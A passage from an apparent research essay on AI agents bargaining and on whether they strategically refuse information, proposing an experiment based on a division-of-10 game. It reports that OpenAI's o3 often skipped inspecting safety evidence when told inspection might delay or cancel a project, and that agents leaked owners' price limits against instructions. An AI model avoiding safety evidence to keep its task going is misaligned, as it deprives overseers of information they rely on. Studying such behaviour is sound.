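The largest contests and field trials show how AI agents bargain, but not what they would do with less information. *Advancing AI Negotiations* (2025) reports a contest with about 120,000 negotiations between agents using prompts written by human entrants. Warmth, dominance and planning all affected the results. Liang and Xu cite 182,812 negotiations and 286 prompt writers, apparently from a later account of the same contest.

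In December 2025, Anthropic ran a trial called Project Deal, in which Claude agents bought and sold real belongings for about 70 employees. In a week, the agents closed 186 deals worth more than $4,000 in total, according to Erdogan and colleagues. More capable agents got better prices, but the trial didn't compare agents that knew their owners' limits with agents that didn't.

An agent that knows its owner's limit may reveal it. In *LLM Rationalis?*, Shah, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) ran 100 negotiations over the price of a house with each of four small OpenAI models. The seller would accept as little as $225,000, and the buyer would pay up to $235,000. Sellers using three of the models often revealed their minimum early, against their instructions. The median price was $225,000 for two of the models, compared with $230,000 among people.

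*MAGPIE* (2025) measured how much private information of any kind agents leaked in negotiations. GPT-4 agents leaked 61% of it when they had to work out for themselves what was sensitive, and 56% when their instructions identified it. More recent models may leak less, but these figures suggest that telling an agent to keep its bargaining limit private does little to protect it.

### A test of public refusal

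No published experiment appears to have let AI agents openly refuse information in a negotiation. Hua's registered trial lets a model choose whether to look, but it concerns blame for a selfish choice rather than negotiation. *Do Frontier Models Seek Safety Evidence Before Acting?* (Tafveez, 2026) let four models decide whether to inspect safety evidence before launching a system. When inspection was free and had no further consequences, all four always inspected the evidence.

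One result came close to strategic ignorance. OpenAI's o3 inspected the evidence only 40% of the time when its prompt said that inspection would create a duty to fix problems and might delay or cancel the project. Without the threat of cancellation, it inspected the evidence 86% of the time. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 always inspected it, even with the threat. But o3 was responding to a fixed rule, and no other player saw its choice and reacted to it. In the main experiment, none of the explanations models gave for skipping the evidence counted as strategic ignorance.

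The division of 10 would make a good test, because Poulsen and Roos's results show how people behave in nearly the same game. Before the first mover makes her demand, the second mover either decides whether he will see it or is given no choice. Researchers would also vary whether she learns if he will see it. To avoid deceiving him, they could tell him that she has either a 10% or a 90% chance of learning his choice, then draw at random to determine whether she does.

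| How the second mover comes to look or not | First mover is told | First mover isn't told |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers decide at random | What is known ignorance worth? | What does ignorance do by itself? |
| He chooses, with a 10% chance that she learns | How does she treat a refusal he expected to stay private? | Does he look when she probably won't find out? |
| He chooses, with a 90% chance that she learns | How does she treat a refusal he expected her to see? | What does he lose if she never hears of his refusal? |

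Suppose she demands 5 if she knows he is blind. Otherwise, she assumes that he looks, and she demands 9. If he looks, he gets 1. If he refuses to look and asks for 5, he expects 0.9 × 5 = 4.5 when his choice has a 90% chance of becoming public, but only 0.1 × 5 = 0.5 when it has a 10% chance. A strategic agent would therefore refuse in the first case and look in the second.

The test could also distinguish between the possible explanations. If ignorance works as a commitment, first movers should demand less when they know the second mover is blind. If first movers follow a fairness norm, they may ask for 5 in every case, and the second mover would then gain nothing by refusing information. An agent with weak strategic skill might refuse information equally often whether or not its choice is likely to become public. Researchers would repeat the game with the same rules in different words to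 check whether the prompt's wording affects the results.

Looking and refusing to look should take the same effort, as with Larson and Capra's two folders. Agents should also play several rounds and remember the results, because people needed practice to learn when to refuse. A second version should have no obvious equal split, since most real negotiations don't have one. A few dozen runs would be enough to detect a difference between public and private refusal rates as large as the one that eventually emerged among Poulsen and Roos's subjects. Detecting a gap as small as 40% versus 58% would take about 120 runs per group.

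Researchers should also repeat the test with agents trained to make a profit. The buyer's ignorance failed against the trained seller, so a refusal that works against today's off-the-shelf models might also fail against a specialised negotiator.
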